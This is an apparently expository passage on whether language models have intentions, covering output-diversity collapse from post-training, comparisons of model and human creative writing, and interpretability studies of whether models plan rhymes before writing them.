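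A switch would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the training text contains many examples of people writing gently to those recovering from illness. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, discuss this problem for studies that describe language models as anxious, addicted or helpless. They audited 43 published studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and none had ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. They describe one remedy, which is to alter the network's internal activity while keeping the input the same, so that the wording of the prompt cannot explain any difference.

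To apply this to the poem, researchers would find the activations that represent the reader's likely reaction and change them from pleasure to distress, without changing the prompt. If the network has only a habit, "wound" should stay about as likely as before, but if a goal guides its choice of words, they should change to suit the new reaction, including in poems unlike those in training. Forbidding "wound", the test suggested by Dennett's approach, would also be evidence of a goal if the model then produced the same effect in a way that had never been rewarded.

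A language model may well have both intentions and habits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that moved around a simple grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached its goal every time, which looks like choosing a means to an end. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them had a key on it that opened nothing. The key still influenced which route the model took. This looks much more like a habit, and the paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

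### Why the range of outputs narrows

The moon table shows partly why post-trained models give less varied answers. With a strong penalty, at β = 1, the reward made the distribution slightly more even and entropy rose. With a weaker penalty, at β = 0.1, almost all the probability went to one word and entropy fell to 0.004 nats. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, showed that this loss of variety follows from the objective. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a commonly used β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely.

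Solving the training problem perfectly can therefore produce a narrow range of answers. The optimum also preserves the base model's relative probabilities for answers that earn equal reward. If "pearl" and "wound" both earned 1, "pearl" would stay twice as likely at any β above zero, because the same multiplier applies to both. GX-Chen and colleagues proposed raising the reward for good answers with low probability under the base model, which made their outputs both better and more varied.

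Human preferences can make the narrowing worse. Reward models usually treat the difference between two rewards as the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one text to the other. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of two synonyms and the base model gives both the same probability. The odds are 1.5, and at β = 0.1 the formula raises them to the tenth power, so the trained model produces the slightly more popular word 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the general result and notes that the model's output no longer reflects raters' near-indifference between the words. Raters also tend to favour text that already has a high probability under a base model, even between equally correct answers, according to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), so the reward pushes in the same direction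 as the base probabilities.

The training procedure adds a feedback loop, because an answer can earn a reward only if the model writes it. If the model attempts the moon line eight times, there is a 43% chance that "wound" never appears and a 17% chance that "pearl" never does. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that correct answers with a higher starting probability are more likely to gain probability and also gain more of it. As these answers become more common, other answers have fewer chances to appear. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run for a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which early gains in accuracy use up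 entropy and progress then stalls.

But supervised fine-tuning can reduce the diversity of a model's answers more than reward training does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 from each stage, measuring how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. In the version that writes out its reasoning, supervised fine-tuning on text from just two other models removed 62% of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. The preference stage removed another 4%, and the reward stage restored about as much. In the version that answers directly, the three stages removed 38%, 23% and 5%, in the same order. Models that went straight from pretraining to reward training kept 93%.

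So most of the narrowing in Olmo 3 came from a stage that still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a narrower range of text. Training by reward had a large effect on some tasks. In the version that answers directly, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics problems, probably because most of them are solved by one dominant method.

Entropy doesn't always fall, either. In the failing runs in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), it rose sharply as the reward collapsed. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one method that had been losing entropy began gaining it rapidly after some numerical fixes. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists several competing explanations for the loss of entropy, including side effects of the rule that limits the size of each update,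 and adds another. Given these possible causes, a chatbot that writes "wound" in every run may have a narrow distribution for reasons unrelated to any aim.

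## How far do models depart from likely text when asked to be creative?

The argument that language models have intentions depends on the factual claim that a model free to be creative often writes something other than the most likely word. Random sampling alone makes this true in a weak sense. But people who take unlikely words as a sign of choice usually make the stronger claim that a model given freedom departs from conventional writing, as a poet does. Studies that compare models with professional writers, with one another and with their own repeated attempts suggest that models do this less than people assume.

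### Models and professional writers

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, had 28 models continue short stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. Anyone can download these models, and the largest has 32 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards. Each model read a story up to some point, then wrote as many tokens as the author's next sentence contained. It sampled from its full distribution, at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. The same model then scored its own continuation and the author's.

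The authors' sentences were about 2 to 4 times as surprising per token as the models' own. For base models, the ratio was between 2.1 and 2.3. Post-training usually raised the ratio, for example from 2.2 to 3.9 for Gemma 3 4B, but hardly changed it for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small.

The 2- to 4-fold difference in surprisal doesn't show that professional writers are that much more unpredictable than models, because a model's own sentences come from the distribution used to score them and the writers' sentences don't. Suppose a poet ends the moon line with the same four words as the model in the earlier example but reverses its preferences, writing "wound" 40% of the time, "pearl" 30%, "coin" 20% and "lantern" 10%. The poet and the model are equally varied, each with an entropy of 1.28 nats. But by the model's probabilities, the poet's words have an average surprisal of 0.4 × 2.30 + 0.3 ×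 1.61 + 0.2 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 0.92, or 1.74 nats, so the poet looks 36% more surprising than the model. The model would look 36% more surprising than the poet if the poet's probabilities were used instead.

Sui was aware of this problem and had an outside model, Llama 3.1 8B, score the authors' sentences and those of four other post-trained models. For the *New Yorker* stories, the ratios of the authors' surprisal to the models' changed as follows:

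| Model | Scored by itself | Scored by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.28 | 1.09 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.30 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.90 | 1.14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.29 | 1.14 |

Most of the difference disappeared, but the authors' sentences still had 2% to 16% higher surprisal in every comparison across both collections.

Sui puts more weight on another measure, pointwise mutual information, which compares a sentence's probability with and without the story that precedes it:

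average over tokens of [ln(probability given the story) − ln(probability without the story)]

A high value means the story makes the sentence much easier to predict. By Llama's scoring, the *New Yorker* stories added 1.31 nats per token to the log probability of the authors' sentences and 1.73 to 1.93 nats to that of the models' sentences. So the models' continuations followed more predictably from what came before. Sui argues that the subtraction cancels the advantage a model has in scoring its own text, but it can't cancel all of it, because the model wrote its sentence with the story in its context, which favours only the first term, the log probability given the story. This gap also shrank when the outside model did the scoring, from 2.20 nats to 0.46 for Olmo 3 7B.

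The finding about post-training is better supported. Sui also measured how surprising each model's text was under that model's own probabilities, and in 18 of 22 comparisons the text was significantly less surprising after instruction tuning. This test needs no outside scorer because it measures how closely a model keeps to its own distribution. The chatbots that people ask for poems therefore tend to stay closer to their own most likely words than base models do.

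The models in this study were asked only to continue a story, without any instruction to be original. It is also unclear how much less predictable text would have improved their writing. An automatic scorer trained on experts' preferences gave slightly higher scores to more surprising sentences, with a correlation of about 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for the models' text.

### Rare phrases and creative ones

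Even a small gap in surprisal might matter if unlikely wording makes writing creative. *Death of the Novel(ty)* tested that link with 26 professional writers, who made 8,618 judgements of individual phrases. In the main study, half of the passages came from *New Yorker* fiction and half from two models whose training text is public. A phrase counted as creative if a writer judged that it was original, made sense by itself and fitted its context. The researchers measured a phrase's rarity by counting word sequences in the models' training text, which runs to trillions of tokens, rather than by using a model's probabilities.

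The odds that a writer would call a phrase creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of rarity. But writers called the rarest quarter of phrases creative in only about 9% of their judgements, so picking out creative phrases by rarity would be wrong most of the time. That share is low partly because they called only about 7% of all the highlighted phrases original. About a quarter of the phrases they called creative were less rare than average.

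A writer admired one common-looking phrase, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", and said it foreshadows the emotional turn of the passage, which counting word sequences could not detect. By contrast, GPT-5 produced "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a very rare sequence that, in a writer's judgement, didn't fit its context.

The rarer a phrase from the two open models was, the less likely the writers were to judge that it fitted the passage. There was no such trend in the human authors' text. This matters because the case that models choose their words rests on words that are both unlikely and apt. The trend in the models is roughly what one would expect if some of the rare phrases were chance draws from the tail of the distribution, although a model could also aim for an effect and misjudge it.

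A follow-up tested two of the strongest models of 2025, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. For each model, the odds that a writer would call one of its phrases creative were about half the odds for a *New Yorker* author's phrase. But each model contributed only five passages, and the plausible range for each odds ratio runs from a little under 0.3 to 0.94. The models were also compared with some of the most carefully edited fiction in English. The results are therefore a weak guide to what models can write at the end of 2026.

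### The same river

Repeated sampling shows whether an image that looks fresh in one answer appears in most of the others. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Plotted by meaning, the answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They also gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, and two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

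Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They dispute that the answers form two clusters. A language model labelled what each answer compared time to, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, followed by a long list of less common comparisons. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85%. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options. This was 3.6 (e^1.28) for the four moon words and 1.86 for the single metaphors about time, pooled across all 15 models.

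Their stronger objection concerns the baseline for the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs, for example a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief, typically score about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. The models' answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The answers do converge, but less than the original comparison implies. "Time" was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

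People might also compare time to a river. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a model that uses it constantly could be faithfully reproducing human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this by collecting metaphors from people online, but they abandoned the data because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories written by models and humans. It uses 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with two stories that different users posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither was likely to have copied the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, wrote two stories for each prompt. Human annotators then read a reference story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When a model had written the reference, they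 chose another model's story over a human's 91% of the time.

More surprisingly, when a person had written the reference, the annotators picked a model's story over another person's 73% of the time. That figure comes from only 11 comparisons, but an automatic method applied to all the stories showed the same tendency. D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models write something like the average human story. That would fit the result, because members of a group typically differ more from each other than from the group's average. For example, the expected squared difference in height between two people picked at random is twice the expected squared difference between one person and the average height.

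An ideal text predictor would reproduce the spread of human stories, so two of its stories would differ as much as two people's. The sameness of models' stories therefore looks more like a product of post-training than of prediction. This fits the narrowing described in connection with reward training. According to Sui, Peter West and Christopher Potts found in 2025 that base models keep more creative diversity than their instruction-tuned versions. More capable models don't seem to regain that diversity. NoveltyBench, a benchmark from 2025, repeats requests such as "Tell me a riddle" and counts only good answers that differ from earlier ones. Schapiro and colleagues report a weak negative correlation (−0.32) between models' scores on it and their general ability, and a stronger one (−0.59) for the measure from *Artificial Hivemind*.

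These findings weaken the claim that models often depart from likely outputs, at least in their ideas. In 50 answers about time, a model may never repeat a sentence but almost always use the same metaphor. This doesn't show that models lack intentions, since a predictable act can be fully intentional.

### What an instruction to be unusual does

Users who want something less obvious usually ask for it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request, including one that cast the model as a poet with startling imagery and one that told it to avoid whatever most language models would say. All five made the answers more varied as measured by embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the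 effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, NoveltyBench also showed only a marginal benefit from a standing instruction to be novel.

Other tests on recent models also found limited gains. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for diversity reduced the overlap in wording between their teaching materials by about a third. The overlap was still 66% higher than in materials written by people, and some of the added variety in mathematics problems came from changing the numbers. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that creative prompting made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models stayed similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. D K and Hatzel showed models all the stories written so far and asked for one as different as possible, but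 the new stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled human ones.

These results make sense once we treat the instruction as part of the text that the model continues. Suppose a user adds "avoid clichés" to the request for a line about the moon, and the invented probabilities change like this:

| | Plain request | With "avoid clichés" |
|---|---|---|
| lantern | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| coin | 0.30 | 0.15 |
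| pearl | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| wound | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Surprisal of "wound" (nats) | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.28 | 1.24 |

As with the request for a surgeon's voice, the prompt has made "wound" the top choice, because the word is likely in a poem that someone has asked to be unusual. The top choice is different, but the entropy has hardly changed, so the probability is spread across words about as widely as before.

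The ten-noun test, in which GPT-5.4 kept naming "quasar", shows this happening in real models. Schapiro and colleagues also compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4, so each list was more unusual, with words further apart in meaning. But the number of different words a model used over 40 lists fell from 296 to 97, which made its next answer much easier to predict.

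Asking a model to be creative makes unusual words more likely. The model may still intend those words, so the instruction's effect isn't evidence against intentions. But it removes one reason to infer them, because a system that only predicted text would also write unusual words when asked.

In a method called verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers in one reply, each with an estimate of its probability, and then draws one from the list. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and Schaeffer and colleagues include it among the prompting methods that raise measured diversity. It probably helps because a model asked for one metaphor for time typically chooses a river, but a model asked for five has to include others. Their own data offer some support for this. Of the 37 things that the models compared time to, 26 appeared only in answers that offered a choice of metaphors.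 The models could produce less common metaphors but seldom did when asked for only one.

Bizarre requests don't seem to make a model's ideas more original. *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) tested ordinary requests, pairs of distantly related concepts, and elaborate contexts that users would be unlikely to type. Most of the study concerns base models, but in this experiment the chatbot Claude Opus 5 developed each input into an idea, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged how far the idea went beyond its nearest known equivalent. The ordinary requests did as well as the improbable ones or better. With about 15 ideas of each kind, and two related models generating and judging them, the result rules out only a large benefit. It may also reflect how post-trained chatbots behave more than the effect of the prompts, since a chatbot could respond to even a very odd input with a familiar idea.

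### Where the variety enters

Ono Filho also built a decoder to favour unlikely words. Where a base model's predictions were moderately uncertain, the decoder gave extra weight to words whose meanings were far from the recent text. The share of four-token sequences that appeared nowhere in the model's training text rose from 21.5% to 45.5%. But when Claude judged longer stretches of free writing, it did not find the ideas any newer. It rated text from this kind of decoder 2.97 out of 10 for surprise and text from ordinary sampling 3.48, a difference within the noise.

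Changing the subject had a clearer effect. Ono Filho let base models write without a task and inserted an opening such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," every few hundred tokens. A judge rated the resulting text 1.2 to 1.4 points more surprising than text generated with only a repetition penalty. Part of this increase came from a flaw in the measurement. When the same few openings were reused in rotation, the model often repeated its own earlier passages word for word, and the judge, which saw only the preceding 600 tokens, rated the repeats as surprising. New material also scored higher, but the documents as a whole read as a series of restarts.

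So an outside nudge had more effect at the level of the subject than at the level of the word. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. In their example, the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers.", the writer has to find "sneakers" first, even though it comes last, because it connects shoes with spies. They call this a leap of thought, a set of random decisions that have to fit together and that the writer makes before producing any output.

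They turned the joke into an artificial task. A hidden network links "parent" items to their "children", and a valid output names two children and then the parent they share, just as the joke mentions the shoes and the spies before the sneakers. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training examples and different from one another. If a model writes 100 outputs and 60 are valid, but 20 of those copy training examples and another 10 are duplicates, it scores 0.30.

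Models trained to predict the next token scored lower, and copied more, than models trained to predict several tokens together. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that learning one token at a time is a poor way to discover the pattern, which lies in the whole sequence. This partly supports people who doubt that prediction can lead to creative leaps. But the next-token models still learned the task, though less efficiently, and they were small. A network trained on vastly more text could make up for the inefficiency.

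The same experiments also undermine the link between creativity and unlikely words. Nagarajan and colleagues put a random string of characters in front of each training example, then gave the trained model new random strings and always took its most likely next word. The outputs were still varied and original, in some cases more so than with temperature sampling. They suspect that the string lets the network settle on one idea before it computes any words. Such an idea would be a plan, and finding out whether ordinary language models form one requires looking at their activations.

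### Does creativity need a creator?

Most of these studies judge creativity by the product. *Death of the Novel(ty)* adopts the standard definition from psychology, which requires a product to be new and appropriate. A reader can check both without knowing how the product was made, so a line that meets both requirements is creative whether a poet, a chatbot or a random process produced it.

Some philosophers think this leaves out something essential. Berys Gaut holds that creativity requires an agent who is responsible for the new and valuable thing in the right way, as do Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes in joint work. A snow crystal can be unique and beautiful, but we don't call the cloud that formed it creative. Likewise, if a printer's error improves a poem, we don't give the printer credit for the improvement.

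Similarly, a short program that Schapiro and colleagues wrote to search for words with distant meanings scored 94.1 on the noun test, compared with 78.4 for the average person and 81.1 for the average language model. It would be absurd to call the program more creative than people. A defender of the product view can reply that the test is at fault because it measures only how different the words are. That reply works for lists of nouns but not for the printer's error, which leaves behind a poem that is both new and good.

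On the other side, judging products has practical advantages. Readers praise anonymous poems without asking how they were written, and an editor who withdrew her praise for a line after learning that it began as a typing mistake would not have found anything wrong with the line. The two views may be about different things, since "creative" can describe a work or the person who made it. The snow crystal is a problem only for someone who infers from a creative work that its maker is creative.

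The argument for intentions infers agency from creative writing, but neither view of creativity supports that inference. If creativity depends only on the product, a model can write creative lines without intending anything. If it requires agency, we have to establish that the model is an agent before we can call its lines creative in the full sense, so the lines can't prove that it is one. A good poem used to be evidence of an agent because every good poem had one behind it, but that was before machines were trained on poems. A model's new poem may be evidence of the poets who came before it, just as a parrot's recital of a sonnet is evidence that a poet existed somewhere.

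The snow crystal and the printer's error may also not show that creativity requires agency. They are disqualified because their merit had nothing to do with why they came about. If raters rewarded a chatbot's lines for being striking, that quality is part of why the model now gives such lines a high probability, so its success is less of an accident than the printer's. But the raters made that judgement, and they made it before this poem existed. A poet also judges the line in front of her and crosses it out if it fails.

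## Do models settle on a later word before writing the words that lead to it?

A writer can finish a rhyming couplet by starting the second line with no ending in mind and looking for a rhyme at the last word, or by picking the rhyming word first and building the line towards it. Both methods could produce the same line, so you can't tell from the finished couplet which one the writer used. Researchers can examine a language model's activations before it writes the line, and several groups have done so since 2025.

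### The carrot couplet

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team trained a second network to approximate most of the model's calculations using 30 million features. A feature is a unit that, unlike most single activations, tends to respond to one thing a person can name, such as a particular word or rhyme. The team then traced which features had led to "rabbit".

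The model did important parts of the calculation on the line break, a token that comes before any word of the second line. There, the sound of "grab it" activated features for the rhyme, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the subject combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

The team then changed these features while the model was running. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line changed well before its last word, with "a powerful" replacing "like a starving". Tracing the word "like" showed that the "rabbit" features had strengthened other features that are active before comparisons, and those raised the probability of "like". Suppressing both rhyme words and adding a feature for "green" changed the ending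 only when the team did it at the line break.

The researchers also added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended on the added word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In both lines the earlier words lead naturally to the new ending. This looks like control, unlike the case of Davidson's climber, who loosens his grip without intending to. A line about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green" is closer to the climber's case, because the earlier words don't prepare for "green".

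Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light". A poet who noticed that she was heading for "green" would probably choose another word, but the model continued toward it and broke the rhyme. The represented word guided the line without any effective check on whether it still fit the couplet. Perhaps the model makes such a check only when it first selects candidate words, before the point where the team intervened.

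Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed these features in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan. They also say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. The carrot couplet therefore shows that one model can plan a line, but not that it usually does.

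### Why reading the activations is not enough

An easier way to look for plans is to train a probe, a simple statistical tool that predicts a later word from the model's current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why a successful probe isn't evidence of a plan. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but it can write the sequence without planning. Probes can also pick up information that a network contains but never uses.

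Even a causal link to the later word is too little. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a network may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would have written "is" in any case. Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for planning:

- Forward planning: a representation of a later word or concept causes the model to write it, more than one token ahead.
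- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context that leads up to it.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a procedure. They look for a feature that promotes some later word, then suppress it at an early point. If this changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the later word from the output, they count the feature as planning. If suppressing it has an effect only immediately before the later word, they count it as improvisation. They exclude cases where the word already appears in the prompt or where the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

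Whether a network uses a piece of information can also depend on the task. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes tests in which a Claude model read a Spanish passage and had to either name its language or continue the text. The word "Spanish" was readable from the activations in both tasks. When the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Finding the word with a probe would therefore not have shown which task depended on it.

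### Smaller and open models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes and makes sense, but no feature met their criteria for planning. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where cues from the sound of "grab it" combined with cues from "had to". A model can therefore write a decent couplet without planning the rhyme in advance.

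The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python calls item 1. After naming the list, the model wrote a comma, which left room to specify the item. A feature for the "1" was already active, eight tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

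Another of their examples is less convincing. They traced a "2" in a mathematical formula back to a first-layer feature on the word "find" in the instructions, more than 150 tokens earlier. That feature meets both criteria, but it can depend only on the text up to "find", so it is hard to see how it could represent a decision to use that formula.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on planning over a much shorter span. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

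The models also choose between "is" and "are" according to a number they have yet to write. Hanna and Ameisen use this to answer the objection that the network simply stores "an accountant" as a single phrase, since "is 1 dog left" is an unlikely phrase to have stored. When the smaller models mistakenly wrote "there are 1 dog", they could work out that one dog was left but did not use that number in time to choose the verb.

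Couplets were harder for these models. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest model ordinarily rhymed about 60% of the time. The words in the middle of the line changed too, but with the last word removed, the altered lines were no more likely than the original ones to lead to the new rhyme. The larger models did show signs of planning over a few words. For example, a feature for "night" could lead to the whole phrase "in the night".

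Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a conclusion more favourable to planning from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They steered a model by taking the average difference between its activations on lines with two different rhymes, such as "sick" and "pain", and adding it to the activations at the end of a new first line. After a first line ending in "brick", one model wrote without steering that a house stood for years "enduring every trick". When steered towards the "pain" rhyme, it wrote "enduring sun and rain".

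To check whether the middle words prepare for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. All 23 models produced the right rhyme more often than chance. In another experiment, steering a model towards a particular answer to a question changed its choice of "a" or "an" before that answer, and this held for every model. Maar and colleagues concluded that this kind of planning is universal.

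### Where the studies disagree

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps explain the disagreement by separating what a probe can read from what a model uses. Ma and Rui studied 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They trained probes to predict the second line's rhyme word from activations at various positions, and measured how much better the probes did at the line break than at the first word after it. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, this advantage was clear only in the largest models. In Gemma-3, it appeared at every size and grew from 0.11 to 0.38. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Networks don't seem to carry much readable information about distant words unless the task requires it.

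Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used the information the probes had detected. They ran a model on two versions of a couplet's first line that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at one position from one run into the other. Copying at the last word often made the second line rhyme with the other version's word. The "fright" couplet could then end "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". Copying at the line break had almost no effect in 13 of the 14 models, including the 70-billion-weight Llama.

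The exception was Gemma-3-27B, in which up to 63% of lines switched to the other rhyme. In the early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line, and from about layer 30 it depended on the line break. Five attention heads, the components that move information between positions, moved most of the rhyme information from that word to the line break. The 63% is a rough estimate because there were only five pairs of prompts, but the difference from the other models is very large.

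Maar and colleagues found much the same when they steered at the line break: the effect was pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Their claim that planning is universal relies on steering at the last word of the first line. Making the activations on "fright" resemble those on "fear" is a lot like changing the word. A model that chose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the next line would also end on a different rhyme, because it would attend to the changed word at that point. So a changed rhyme is weak evidence of planning when researchers steer at the word to be rhymed.

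| Study | Models | Could researchers change the rhyme or final word from the end of the first line? | Did the words before it prepare for the new ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, at the line break, in 70% of 25 poems | Yes, in the published examples |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, carrot couplet | No | No |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Yes at the last word; at the line break, clearly in two | Yes, more than chance |
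| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 up to 14B | In the larger models, about 40% of the time | They changed, but without making it likelier |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Often at the last word; at the line break, in one | Not tested |

The evidence for planning in small models therefore depends on the middle words. The fill-in test used by Maar and colleagues suggests that those words favour the rhyme, although a shared subject could explain some of this. A first line about darkness makes a second line about darkness likely, and such lines often end in "night" or "light". Hanna and Ameisen's test may instead have hidden a small contribution from the middle words, because they kept steering while the model generated the last word.

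*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) adds evidence against early planning in two of the smallest models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Adding a feature for a new rhyme word worked only at the last position of the prompt, directly before the word was due. Jacopin first presented this as matching the Anthropic result, but a July 2026 correction reports that the line break has no causal effect in these models.

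Many of these experiments concern a rhyme sound rather than a particular word. A model that represents that a line must end in "-ight" still has to choose between "night", "light" and "fight". In the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku did represent particular words, but "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, so it may not have settled on either. It is closer to Bratman's player of two linked video games, who tries for each of two targets but can't intend to hit both, than to a poet who has made up her mind.

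### Newer Claude models

Most of the open models in these studies are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. The best evidence about more capable models comes from Anthropic, which can examine the internals of its own models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in English and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit.

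These descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so the team tested this one by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the new description into activations, and used the difference to steer the model at the line break. The model could then write "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked only about half the time, and some results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit evidently changed the model's target, but the model didn't always write a workable line to reach it.

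The workspace paper reports a similar test with the first line "The soldier marched into the night". The model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced its representation of the upcoming word "fight" with one of "light", the ending became "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. This is only one example, and "morning" goes so naturally with "light" that the new representation might have promoted it by association. The "like" in the carrot couplet is better evidence, because "like" has no special connection with rabbits. For "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen tested the association explanation by blocking every indirect route through the network. Most of the effect disappeared, so the features for "accountant" acted mainly through other features that select the article.

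### Is a plan only a forecast?

The strongest reply from the statistical side is to accept all of this and argue that predicting people's next words really well requires anticipating where their sentences are going. As the forum post *anticipation in llms* points out, people usually have a rough idea of where a sentence is going before they write it. This is especially clear in a couplet, where poets choose words to set up a rhyme, and a network that ignored the coming rhyme would predict those words badly.

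A small calculation shows how far this reply reaches. Suppose that a network, having read the carrot line and "His hunger was", expects the line to end in "rabbit" with a probability of 0.7 and in "habit" with 0.3. The next word is "like" in 60% of lines that end in "rabbit" and 10% of those that end in "habit". The right forecast for "like" combines the two:

probability of "like" = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

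Removing "rabbit" from the calculation lowers the probability of "like" to 0.10. A system that only predicted text, and did so by working out the likely ending first, would respond to the suppression of "rabbit" just as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. It would also meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

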